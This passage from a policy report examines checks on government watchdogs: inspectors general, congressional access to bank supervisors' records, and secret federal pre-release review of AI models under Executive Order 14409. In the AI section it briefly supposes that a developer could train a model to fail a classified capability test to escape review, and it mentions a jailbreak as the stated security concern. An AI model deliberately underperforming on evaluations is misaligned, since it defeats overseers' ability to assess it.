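This arrangement offers some protection from the White House but makes the inspector general dependent on the people the office oversees. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Rick Scott proposed having the president appoint the Fed's inspector general instead. In Vote Smart's *Ahead of Subcommittee Hearing, Senators Warren, Scott Criticize Failures of Fed IG*, they accused an earlier inspector general of trying to keep a job paying over $350,000 a year. Their proposal looks riskier since the 2025 removals, because it would make the inspector general more dependent on the president, though less dependent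 on the Fed.

### Should the president be able to remove a watchdog?

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and antitrust agency, from removal at will. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so officials who use that power must answer to the president, who must be free to remove them.

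Soskin (2025), a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, made a similar argument in the inspectors general's lawsuit in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin*. He argued that removal at will was the overwhelming default and that its narrow exceptions did not cover inspectors general.

A practical argument also supports this view. Inspectors general can demand documents from private companies, and some of their agents carry guns and make arrests. An inspector general who abuses these powers or does the job badly should answer to someone, and voters can at least hold the president responsible.

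Inspector-general review is less reliable when the president, or someone close to the president, is behind the misuse, because the president can remove the official best placed to expose it. Removal may not be necessary, since an inspector general who expects to lose the job may never open an inquiry. The FDIC reviews did not test whether an inspector general would investigate a president, because the pressure they documented went no higher than senior agency officials.

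An inspector general also takes much less control away from the president than a protected regulator does. Regulators make rules and bring cases against companies, while inspectors general mostly examine their own agencies and cannot order a regulator to change course. A president can reject their recommendations and defend that choice in public. The case for letting a president remove inspectors general without a reason is therefore weaker, although the courts may disagree.

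### Making watchdogs harder to stop

In 2007 members of Congress proposed fixed terms for inspectors general, removal only for cause, advance notice of removals, and direct notice to Congress of their budget requests (Congressional Research Service, 2007). The next year Congress required advance notice of removals and added some budget protection, but it did not set fixed terms or limit removal to cause.

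Allowing removal only for cause would protect an inspector general most directly. *Slaughter* makes such a rule legally doubtful, but the Court did not decide whether Congress can still protect "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official. Inspectors general probably belong in this group. Older decisions let Congress protect some inferior officers appointed by department heads, so protection may be most likely to survive for inspectors general appointed by the agencies they watch.

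Lower courts are already testing these limits. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* reports that an appeals court was due to hear a case this autumn about the removal of two immigration judges. Wagner (2026) reports in *Judge* that a federal judge in October rejected the administration's claim that civil service protections unlawfully limit the president's power. If the judge's view prevails, an inspector general's staff would keep their civil service protections even if the inspector general had none.

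A fixed term would do little by itself, because the president could still remove the inspector general before it ended. It would at least ensure that a weak inspector general eventually left. But it would also create regular vacancies, and presidents have been slow to fill the post at the FDIC.

The president could not block or remove a watchdog that answered to Congress. The Government Accountability Office already answers to Congress, and only Congress can remove its head before the 15-year term ends. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. Such a watchdog therefore could not prosecute, but it could investigate and report, which would be enough to expose informal pressure. However, a Congress controlled by the president's party may not want to investigate.

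**Automatic referral** would let an inquiry continue after an agency head stopped it. The inspector general would have to preserve the evidence and pass it to an outside reviewer with the necessary security clearances. The Government Accountability Office would be a better choice than another inspector general, whom the same president could remove. Referral would not limit anyone's power to remove an inspector general, so it should be easier to defend in court than a rule allowing removal only for cause. The executive branch might still refuse to hand over its most sensitive files.

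The same rule should apply when a president removes an inspector general who has inquiries open. The removal would have to trigger the referral automatically, because a president can ignore a duty to notify Congress, as Trump did in January 2025. Lawfare (2025) argued days after those removals that inspectors general's independence depended less on legal protections than on whether Congress defended the inspectors general. Referral would give Congress the evidence it needed to defend them, but could not make it act.

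## What Congress can see and what it does with it

If a president removed an inspector general and the open files passed to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress would still have to decide what to do with them. Congress can already obtain most supervisory records. Since 2013, House committees have used that access to investigate Operation Choke Point, the campaign against refund anticipation loans, and the pause letters. The committees released emails that the agencies would never have published, but they also drew some conclusions that went beyond the evidence.

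### How lawmakers get the records

A committee usually starts with a letter from its chair asking an agency for documents. The agency cannot rely on Exemption 8 to refuse, because FOIA's exemptions do not authorise withholding information from Congress. In January 2014 Darrell Issa and Jim Jordan, the Republicans who chaired the House Oversight Committee and one of its subcommittees, asked the Justice Department for its records on Operation Choke Point and received 853 pages. In June they asked the FDIC, which handed over more than 7,500 pages.

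If an agency refuses a committee's request for information, the committee can issue a subpoena, but it may struggle to enforce one against the executive branch. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute officials for contempt of Congress. In 2012 it declined to prosecute its own head, Attorney General Eric Holder, after the House held him in contempt. A committee can sue instead, but the case may outlast the Congress in which it was filed. Lawmakers also have less financial leverage over bank regulators than over most agencies, because the FDIC, the OCC and the Federal Reserve do not depend on annual appropriations.

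Agencies also brief committee staff in private, which is quick but lets the agency choose what to say. A Justice Department official briefed congressional staff about Operation Choke Point on 20 September 2013. At the time, the department described the operation's aim as fighting consumer fraud. Eleven days earlier, department staff had written in an internal memorandum that banks might be dropping legitimate lenders, and that this should not change their plans. The committee found the memorandum among the 853 pages and quoted it in its first staff report, *The Department of Justice's "Operation Choke Point"* (House Oversight Committee, 2014).

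Examiners can also give evidence to Congress. An examiner who discloses what is in a bank's examination report can go to prison for up to a year, unless Congress or an authorised committee directs the disclosure, according to PolicyRisk's online guide to the statute, *Title 18, §1906*.

Committees have few staff of their own, so they rely on inspectors general and GAO for longer inquiries. GAO's *Proposed Bill to Provide the Comptroller General with Explicit Authority* (1977) comments on a bill to give GAO explicit authority to audit bank supervision. Congress passed such a law the next year. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance*, the regulators must give GAO samples of their examination reports, with related correspondence and examiners' working papers. The auditors who reviewed Operation Choke Point for the FDIC's inspector general did not read the examiners' working papers.

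The same law limits GAO in several ways:

- GAO may examine an open bank on its premises only if the bank's regulator consents in writing.
- It may not audit the Fed's decisions on monetary policy or its transactions with foreign central banks.
- It may not publicly identify an open bank or a bank's customer, although it may identify them to the committees responsible for banking.
- When it audits certain emergency lending programmes, it must withhold borrowers' names even from Congress until the Fed publishes them.

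The first limit matters most for informal pressure because a bank's own notes may be the only record of a supervisor's phone call, and the agency under review can stop GAO from going to the bank to look for them. The last limit is odd because the Fed must tell the committees within seven days who received emergency loans, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures and Congressional Oversight* (2023).

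GAO can work quickly when lawmakers agree on a question. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, and on 28 April GAO published a review requested by both the chair and the senior minority member of the House Financial Services Committee. The review drew on confidential supervisory records.

### What a chair can get that a minority member cannot

The majority party chooses each committee's chair, who decides which hearings to hold. In most House committees the chair can also issue subpoenas alone. The ranking member, who leads the committee's minority members, can write to an agency but cannot compel an answer without votes from the majority. In 2017 the Justice Department said that individual members, including ranking members, have no authority to conduct oversight unless their chamber or committee delegates it. An agency may still answer their letters, but it can choose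 what to disclose.

In 2022, Senator Pat Toomey, then the ranking Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, asked the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City about its decision to revoke an institution's master account, which gives direct access to the Fed's payment systems. Hagerty (2026), a Republican senator, writes in a letter urging regulators to change their secrecy rules that the bank's president refused, saying the information was confidential. According to Toomey's staff, the president had earlier acknowledged that it was not. A committee chair could have sought a subpoena, but Toomey and three colleagues could only write again.

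Minority members have other ways to get information. GAO gives requests from ranking members the same priority as requests from chairs. A 1928 law also requires agencies to answer requests from any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, so the minority can use it without the majority's support. An appeals court ruled in 2020 that members could sue to enforce this law. In 2023 the members dropped their case and the Supreme Court vacated the ruling, which left it uncertain whether members can enforce the law in court.

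The secrecy provisions in the law on GAO audits do not let a regulator withhold information from a committee responsible for banking "or any member of such committee". A regulator therefore cannot cite those provisions to refuse a minority member's request, but the member still has no way to force the regulator to answer.

### The Choke Point documents

In August 2013 Representative Luetkemeyer and 30 other members of Congress complained to the FDIC and the Justice Department about pressure on banks. The FDIC's chairman, Martin Gruenberg, replied that the agency was concerned with how banks managed risky customers, not with the customers' lawful business. In April 2014 the FDIC's acting general counsel told a House committee that the agency had no substantive involvement in Operation Choke Point. Representatives Issa and Jordan then cited Justice Department memos that contradicted this, and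 in July the counsel acknowledged that FDIC lawyers had discussed legal theories with the department and reviewed its documents.

The FDIC withdrew its list of risky merchants on 28 July, less than two months after the committee asked for the agency's records. The request may not have been the only reason, since payday lenders had sued the agency in June. But the FDIC had defended the list for almost a year before Congress began to examine its files.

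The House Oversight Committee's staff report of December 2014 described the contents of the FDIC's 7,500 pages. One lawyer wrote that a senior official wanted to "stop our banks from facilitating payday lending". Another official wanted the chairman's letters to Congress to mention pornography whenever they discussed payday lenders, to convey how unsavoury such businesses were. In drafts of its guidance on payment processors, the FDIC had told banks to judge each relationship on its own facts and acknowledged that some merchants on the list might be legitimate. It removed both statements from the final version.

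The staff concluded that the FDIC had deliberately targeted lawful industries, including coin and gun dealers. Two days after the report appeared, a member of Congress asked for a review of five FDIC officials' conduct. Gruenberg passed the request to the FDIC's inspector general a week later (Gibson, 2016, *IG statement before the Committee on Financial Services, U.S. House of Representatives*).

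### Why the inspector general was milder

The inspector general's auditors read all the pages the FDIC had given the committee. Nine months later, they reached different conclusions on most points.

| Question | House staff report, December 2014 | Inspector general's audit, September 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| What part did the FDIC play in Operation Choke Point? | It was an active partner | Its part was inconsequential |
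| Did the FDIC have a basis for its list? | It recorded none | Payments companies treated nearly every type of merchant on it as risky |
| Did it press banks over payday lending? | Yes, out of personal hostility | Yes, but the five officials had no personal or political agenda |
| Did it press banks over other merchants? | Yes | The auditors found no case in their sample |

The auditors have the stronger evidence on the first question. The committee's staff concluded that two FDIC lawyers had used a database of subpoenaed records for months. The staff relied on emails giving the lawyers access to the database and on memoranda in which the Justice Department called the FDIC a "partner agency". The auditors could ask what happened after the lawyers got access, and learned that an FDIC legal executive had told them not to use the database.

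The lack of any written reasoning for the list gives some support to the committee staff's suspicion that it might only record its writers' opinions. But officials may have reasons they never write down, and the auditors showed that businesses with no political motive had similar concerns. The committee had better evidence of what the FDIC wanted the list to do. FDIC staff had told colleagues that Gruenberg wanted it more prominent, and one worried that banks would miss it if it came late in the document.

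The auditors and the committee agreed that the FDIC had put pressure on banks over payday lending but disagreed about why. The auditors interviewed the officials, who had good reason to describe their own motives favourably. The committee had the officials' emails, including one in which an official said they "literally cannot stand payday". The emails make it hard to believe that personal views played no part, but they do not prove that hostility drove every decision, because an official can loathe a product and also sincerely think it is risky for banks.

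Neither source settles whether the FDIC pressed banks over other merchants. The committee cited agreements between banks and FDIC regional offices, and policies that banks had submitted under formal orders. Some of these barred payment processing for gun dealers. The documents show that the list influenced banks' rules, but not whether an examiner insisted on the gun restrictions or a cautious bank copied them from the list. The auditors saw the documents too, but their finding covered only the banks in their sample.

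The auditors asked whether the FDIC had acted within its powers and followed its policies, while the committee asked whether it had singled out lawful businesses. A regulator with broad powers can single out lawful businesses without exceeding those powers or breaking its policies. The committee's staff also worked for the chair who had accused the FDIC and, unlike the inspector general, did not have to print the agency's reply. But they reproduced many of the emails, so readers could check the accusations against them.

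### Publishing the refund-loan report

The inspector general finished the 180-page report on refund anticipation loans in February 2016 but published only a summary. At a hearing on 16 March, Fred Gibson, the acting inspector general, explained that the law barred public release of some of the full report's information about open banks, supervisory matters and individuals. The House Financial Services Committee had the full text, and its members read parts of it aloud, according to the transcript in the committee's *The FDIC's Targeting of Refund Anticipation Loans* (2017).

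Gibson told the subcommittee that the banks had never lost more than 2 per cent on these loans in the years the inquiry covered, and that the FDIC's reasons for opposing them had changed over time. When asked who had decided to end the loans, he said the decision was "made by no one, but it was made by everyone". He could find no document that named a decision-maker.

The questions split along party lines. Republicans said the FDIC had abused its power. Sean Duffy, the Republican chairing the hearing, cited an email reporting that Gruenberg wanted to act against a lender before issuing guidance. Al Green, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, got Gibson to agree that the email was hearsay, and repeated the FDIC's arguments that the loans were costly and the events five years old. But Emanuel Cleaver, another Democrat, supported Gibson's proposals for clearer guidance and better appeals.

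The redacted version that a House committee later posted included details the summary left out. The committee could publish more than the inspector general because the Constitution largely protects members of Congress from prosecution and lawsuits over their legislative work. An inspector general who shares a full report with Congress can therefore get most of it published if a committee wants to publish it.

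### The request for unredacted pause letters

The FDIC redacted the names of banks in the crypto records it released in February 2025. On 27 February the House Oversight Committee (2025) asked for unredacted copies of those records, of the 25 pause letters already released, and of everything else the FDIC had examined in its own review of crypto supervision. The committee's chair, James Comer, gave the agency until 13 March. He wanted to know whether banks or government officials were responsible for cutting off crypto companies.

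With the names, investigators could have asked the banks that question directly. But Comer's letter already expressed concern about the previous administration's "overreach" and praised the FDIC's new leadership. He copied the committee's ranking Democrat, Gerald Connolly, but told the FDIC to arrange delivery with the majority's staff.

The House Oversight Committee (2025) concluded in its year-end summary that regulators had issued secret pause letters and used their power to "suppress entire industries they opposed".

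The majority staff of another committee, the House Financial Services Committee (2025), gave a fuller account in a report published on 1 December 2025. They drew on two hearings, more than 20 letters and thousands of pages of documents, and cited the redacted pause letters that the FDIC had made public. They wrote that the FDIC had used the pause letters to "force banks to stop offering banking services" to crypto firms, but most of these letters concerned products that banks wanted to sell to their own customers. The staff also said that at least 30 companies and people had lost access to banking, and cited an interview with the investor Marc Andreessen on Joe Rogan's podcast.

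According to unpublished agency documents, the report's most useful new evidence, the FDIC had withdrawn from joint work on crypto with other regulators by May 2022, about three months after Gruenberg replaced a chair appointed by President Trump. The regulators had been developing minimum standards for banks that dealt in stablecoins. If the account is right, the FDIC was asking banks to wait while withdrawing from work that might have produced clear rules. But the report cites the documents only as "on file with Republican Committee staff", so readers cannot check them.

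The staff urged Congress to pass several bills, including one that would create an independent body to hear banks' appeals against examiners' findings. Such a body would help a bank that could prove what its supervisor had done, whichever party held the White House.

### Briefing a few leaders in secret

The Congressional Research Service warns that wider access to bank supervisors' files could lead to improper disclosure, and notes that Congress has set up safeguards for other sensitive information, such as classified intelligence. Under the strictest of these, the president tells only eight members of Congress about an especially sensitive covert operation: the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the chairs and ranking members of the two intelligence committees. This limits how many people know the secret while keeping both parties informed.

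But these members can do little if they learn of misuse. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a secret briefing about the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance of Americans. He sent Vice President Cheney a handwritten letter saying he could not evaluate the programme without consulting staff or lawyers, and kept a copy in a safe. The public learned of the programme from the New York Times in December 2005.

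A member in that position could reveal the secret on the Senate floor without facing prosecution, but the Senate could punish the member, and the disclosure might do real damage. The Senate can also vote to release classified information over the president's objection, but a minority member who discovers misuse would need votes from the president's allies.

Congress loosened these arrangements slightly in 2010. The president must now tell the other members of the intelligence committees that a restricted briefing has taken place and give them a general description of its subject. After 180 days the president must either give them full access or explain in writing why access should stay restricted.

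Few records of pressure on banks need this much secrecy. A committee can read a request that a bank drop a payday lender without endangering anybody, and its staff can black out the bank's name before publishing the request. If disclosure would be dangerous, members briefed on the subject should at least be able to bring staff with security clearances and to send a complaint to GAO or an inspector general without a vote.

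### Do committees investigate only the other party?

One objection to relying on Congress is that committees investigate the other party's administration and spare their own. The timing of the three inquiries largely supports this objection.

| Inquiry | House majority | President during the inquiry | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Choke Point, 2013–2014 | Republican | Obama | Obama's Justice Department and the FDIC under Gruenberg |
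| Refund anticipation loans, 2016 | Republican | Obama | FDIC officials, including Gruenberg |
| Crypto, 2023–2025 | Republican | Biden, then Trump | Biden's regulators |

In March 2022, when Democrats controlled both chambers, the FDIC sent the earliest of the pause letters it later released. Republicans took over the House in January 2023 and held their first hearing on the treatment of crypto on 9 March. Democrats may not have known about the letters, which were secret, but Republicans began asking questions almost as soon as they could.

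The refund-loan hearing is more revealing. The campaign began with a question from Sheila Bair, a Republican appointed by President George W. Bush. At the hearing, Duffy presented Bair mainly as misled by staff, but asked whether Gruenberg, the Democrat running the agency in 2016, was negligent or complicit.

The 2025 report on crypto shows how a committee may overlook supervisory pressure when its own party is in power. It lists as progress an OCC policy of considering "politicized or unlawful debanking" when the agency decides on banks' applications and rates their lending to local communities. This policy also uses supervisory power to influence which customers a bank keeps. It is less worrying than a secret request to drop a customer because it is public and encourages banks to serve customers. But the report does not address what examiners might say about the policy in private. The OCC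 (2025) welcomed the report the same day, and its head said the report "confirms what many have long suspected".

Lawmakers do sometimes question an administration of their own party. After the bank failures of 2023, the Democratic chair and majority members of the Senate Banking Committee asked GAO to re-examine supervision under a Democratic president. In 2025 the Republican senators Collins and Grassley challenged the Trump administration's decision to withhold money from the council of inspectors general. Lawmakers seem more willing to question their own side after a visible failure, such as a bank collapse, than over quiet pressure on an industry their party dislikes. Republicans ran all three inquiries into pressure on banks, so those inquiries cannot show whether Democrats would behave differently.

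Evidence gathered for partisan reasons can still be true. The FDIC's emails about payday lending were real, and political opponents had the strongest incentive to read 7,500 pages of them. Delay is a greater problem than partisan motive, because if one party controls the White House and both chambers of Congress, an official who presses banks on its behalf may face no hostile committee until after the next election, which can be two years away.

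### Sending records to both parties

Congress could reduce this delay by requiring agencies to send certain records to the chair and the ranking member at the same time, without waiting for a request. The JAWBONE Act would require this for its unredacted log. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has considered requiring regulators to identify confidentially every bank with a poor rating or an active formal or informal enforcement action. That would help lawmakers spot failing banks but could miss pressure on a healthy one.

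A better rule would cover each written request that a bank drop a customer or pause a lawful product. Under its 2015 policy, the FDIC already had to give its board a quarterly report on requests to close deposit accounts, so it could have sent Congress the same report. The reports could leave out the bank's finances, so that a leak would be unlikely to start a run. Regular reporting also has a precedent in a 1989 law that required bank regulators to give Congress yearly figures on their formal and informal actions. Congress repealed the requirement in 1996.

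Automatic reports would still miss requests officials make by phone. Hagerty has proposed letting banks voluntarily share confidential supervisory records with members of Congress, on a confidential basis. A bank could then take its notes of a call to a member of either party, and a committee chair who wanted to protect the administration could not stop it. The member would hear only the bank's side, and a bank that feared its supervisor might still stay silent, particularly if it had to tell the agency what it had shared.

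The ranking member also needs a way to check what a bank or an automatic report reveals. GAO is the natural choice, because the minority can already ask it for a review and it can read the regulator's correspondence. For such reviews, Congress could drop the rule that GAO needs the regulator's consent to visit a bank. GAO could then compare the bank's notes with the agency's files even if the agency and the committee's chair objected.

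## Secret federal review of AI models and the checks that reach it

The United States has no agency that supervises AI developers the way the FDIC supervises banks, but since June 2026 several federal offices have reviewed some of the most capable AI models before their release, under rules they have shown only to selected companies. The government has not named a statute that authorises this review, so general laws on records, inspectors general and Congress determine which checks apply. Those laws cover some of these offices much better than others.

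### Executive Order 14409

Anthropic and OpenAI have let the government test their models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. President Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May 2026 that would have given such reviews a more formal structure, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had phoned the president that morning without other officials' knowledge. Sacks reportedly raised the industry's fear that a voluntary review would become a licensing system. The public learned of the call only because officials told reporters.

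Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, the review works like this:

1. Agencies build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks, and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models cross the threshold. These are "covered frontier models".
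3. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access.

Section 3(c) of the order states that none of this authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order does not require officials to record their conversations with developers, report to Congress or publish the rules of the review. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that thought officials had abused the review could not sue under the order itself.

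### The export-control action against Anthropic

Ten days later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, acted against two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, alleges in its lawsuit's *Complaint* (2026) that the bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply and that the government had never before used this legal authority to control access to an AI model.

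In a letter to the administration, five Democratic senators described what followed (U.S. Senate, 2026). Commerce told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department cited a national security concern but did not say what it was. Later accounts described it as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. After two weeks of private negotiation, Commerce let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls completely. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited its newest model, GPT-5.6, to selected partners at the government's request, without any public order.

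Some observers doubted the official reason. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports one commentator's suspicion that the government was less concerned about the model than eager to hurt Anthropic, with which it had been feuding over military uses of Claude. The feud is documented, but it does not prove a motive. An inspector general could test the suspicion by comparing the evidence the bureau had on 12 June with how it had handled similar flaws in other companies' models.

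### The charge of licensing in practice

Critics on the right and the left concluded that the government was licensing AI models without admitting it. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the review voluntary "in name only". Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes the review as continuing the administration's habit of governing by broad executive discretion.

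NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* takes section 3(c) more seriously. It reads the order as ruling out an "FDA for AI", an agency that would have to approve every model as the Food and Drug Administration approves new drugs. But the classified test would also be a strong foundation for such an agency.

Section 3(c) prevents anyone from reading that section of the order as a licensing power, but it leaves agencies' existing powers in place, and Commerce used one of them in June. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that developers may decline to take part and leave gaps in the review. Both problems can exist at once, since a small developer may ignore the review while a large one remembers that Anthropic lost two products in an afternoon. Two interventions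 in one month are not much evidence of a system, but banks did not need to see many other banks punished before they dropped payday lenders. A developer likewise has little to gain by refusing a small request and could lose a launch.

### A framework that few have seen

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and on 3 August an official said they had met the deadline. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the details. Forlini (2026), a Fortune reporter, wrote that representatives of several large technology companies travelled to Washington the next day to review the text.

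The non-profit's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) collects leaked details of the framework from press reports. The framework covers closed models, which developers do not release for download, if they have advanced capabilities that could threaten national security. It apparently does not define these terms clearly. During the 30 days a model spends in a high-security environment, access is restricted even for the developer's employees, and each access is logged. Such a log would show who had opened the model, but not which official had phoned the company about it.

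Officials told reporters that they were keeping the framework secret for national security reasons and because it was still evolving, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). One official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios noted that the order does not require publication.

Security is a good reason to keep the test itself secret, but a much weaker reason to keep the procedure secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail them to avoid review, and a hostile government could learn which abilities worry the United States. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, cites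 export controls as a precedent. The government has long published the encryption strength or processor speed at which those controls apply, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

The argument that the document is still changing is weaker, since agencies often publish draft rules and revise them. Secrecy may also undermine the review. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a process they knew little about.

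Unpublished rules also make improper pressure harder to prove. The FDIC's auditors could say that the Chicago letter against payday lending broke policy because a written FDIC policy allowed such lending. A developer that has never read the framework cannot tell an official that a request falls outside it. Officials may also be disclosing less about the tests. De Mooy writes that the administration reportedly told Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, to stop publishing its assessments.

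### *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*

On 7 August Protect Democracy sent nearly identical FOIA requests to four offices: the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy from within the White House complex; the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; Commerce's export-control bureau; and the Treasury. The group's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) asked for the text of the framework, the names of participating companies, the legal authority for the review, and the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a Treasury-led clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes the clearinghouse as separate from the review of models.

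The requester said it was not seeking classified material and asked for fast treatment. Only the Office of the National Cyber Director responded to the request for fast treatment within ten days. It wrote that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. El-Mallawany (2026) presented this reply to the court in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*. The science office asked the requester to resubmit its request by another route, and Commerce and the Treasury did not reply in time. Months earlier, the cyber office had proposed its first FOIA rules in *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (Office of the National Cyber Director, 2026) and promised the "fullest possible disclosure".

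Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked the court to order the government to produce the records by the end of the month. It argued that the records' value was "measured in weeks", because developers released new models every few weeks or months and each might be reviewed under rules that outsiders could not examine. Arthur Rothrock, who runs a legal software company that had filed its own suit against the government in June, supported the motion in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). Groups as politically different as Americans for Prosperity and the Center for American Progress signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

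In a joint report to the court on 15 September, the group narrowed its request to four categories. But the government then declined to produce key documents despite an agreement that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October the cyber director's office responded for all four defendants that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and was withholding all of them. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), published by Bot Mutiny, a small website that tracks AI disputes, summarises the accompanying index.

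| Records | Pages | Date | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1 (national security), 3 (another statute), 5 (internal or privileged advice) |
| A draft of the executive order | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling developers which trusted partners could use a model early | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

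The exemption claims vary in strength. Exemption 4 fits the names of the trusted partners, because the government says it took them from confidential customer lists. Exemption 5 fits the draft order. It fits the framework less well, because the framework is no longer a draft and officials have already gone over it with companies, so it isn't purely internal.

Exemption 1 is more puzzling because it covers only properly classified records, and a White House official had implied in August that the framework was unclassified. The official may have been wrong, or someone may have classified the framework later, which the rules allow even after a FOIA request if a senior official takes part. The statute cited under Exemption 3, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, mainly protects threat information that companies share with the government, so it is not obvious why it would protect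 rules the government wrote. A judge could settle some of this by reading the seven pages privately, but judges usually defer to the executive on national security. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions when it published its summary on 6 November.

The index still showed the public that on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, officials began telling developers which partners they could serve, so they were making these decisions before they had finished the rules. The government identified the draft order, written between the cancelled ceremony and the signing, as the record on its legal authority. Protect Democracy had an index 12 weeks after its request, whereas in Coinbase's suit History Associates waited almost a year for the FDIC's. The index is in effect a short contact log, but it covers only written approvals and exists only because someone sued.

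### Which checks reach which office

The order does not require any of the offices to log its contacts with developers, although the JAWBONE Act would require a log of requests about model outputs. Which other checks apply depends on where an official works.

| Office | Role | Inspector general | Who in the agency can stop an inquiry | Access for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Decides which models are covered | Its own, and the Defense Department's | The defense secretary, on certain security grounds | FOIA, but a 1959 law protects information about the NSA's activities |
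| Commerce | Ordered the June suspension; advises on the framework | Yes | Nobody | FOIA, but export law protects much of what companies submit |
| Treasury | Helps design the framework; leads GOLD EAGLE | Yes | The Treasury secretary, on certain grounds | FOIA |
| Homeland Security | Helps design the framework | Yes | The homeland security secretary, on certain grounds | FOIA |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Advises on the framework; receives customer lists | None | Not applicable | FOIA |
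| Office of Science and Technology Policy | Advises on the framework | None | Not applicable | FOIA |
| The president's immediate staff | Chief of staff advises on the framework | None | Not applicable | None until five years after the president leaves |

The president can remove any of these inspectors general. Commerce is the easiest of the agencies to inspect, because its secretary has no power to stop an inquiry. The hardest offices to inspect are in the White House complex, and one of them, the cyber director's office, seems to handle the most valuable decisions. Developers sent it their customer lists, and the 28 messages gave some of those customers early access to new models. De Mooy counted about 100 organisations with early access and found no published criteria for choosing them.

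An outsider can sue the Office of the National Cyber Director under FOIA, but according to its *FOIA and Legal* page, the office does not process requests for the White House Office, where the president's closest aides work. Those aides' papers fall under the Presidential Records Act. Records from Trump's first term have only now become open to requests, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation has asked for visitor logs that Trump had refused to disclose. If Trump leaves office in January 2029, nobody will be able to request an aide's notes about an AI developer until 2034, and the law lets presidents restrict some categories of records for up to 12 years.

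Even that timetable may not hold. American Oversight's *Presidential Records are Public Records* (2026) says the group and three others asked an appeals court in August to stop the administration from evading the Act. Former officials who served presidents of both parties filed the *Brief of Amici Curiae by Former National Security Council Officials* (2026) on how the Act affects White House staff.

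Congress has uneven access too. The NSA must keep the two intelligence committees informed of its intelligence activities, but testing an American company's product may not count as one. Lawmakers have better access to export-control information. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Commerce must give it to a committee with jurisdiction if either the chair or the ranking member asks. Without the majority's support, a ranking Democrat could therefore request what the bureau had obtained from Anthropic, although members cannot publish confidential material unless the full committee agrees. No similar rule covers the voluntary framework, but the Government Accountability Office could examine it. The office has already audited the cyber director's work on national strategy.

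In their letter of 3 August, the five senators asked which legal powers officials rely on when they request changes to a model "formally or informally", particularly if they mention export controls as the alternative. They also asked how officials record those requests. The administration had 30 days to reply.

Bills before Congress deal mostly with what companies must disclose. De Mooy writes that the AI Incident Reporting Act would require Commerce to notify congressional leaders and relevant committees after receiving a report of a serious incident. Congress would then learn about a model that had helped to attack a hospital, but not about an official who had pressured its developer. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would add independent audits and security tests. De Mooy's own proposals come closer to checking officials: yearly figures on how many models the government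 reviewed and with what result, prompt public notice of any restriction, and a duty to alert an inspector general or Congress if reviewers fail to report.

### How long an AI overseer's secrets stay dangerous

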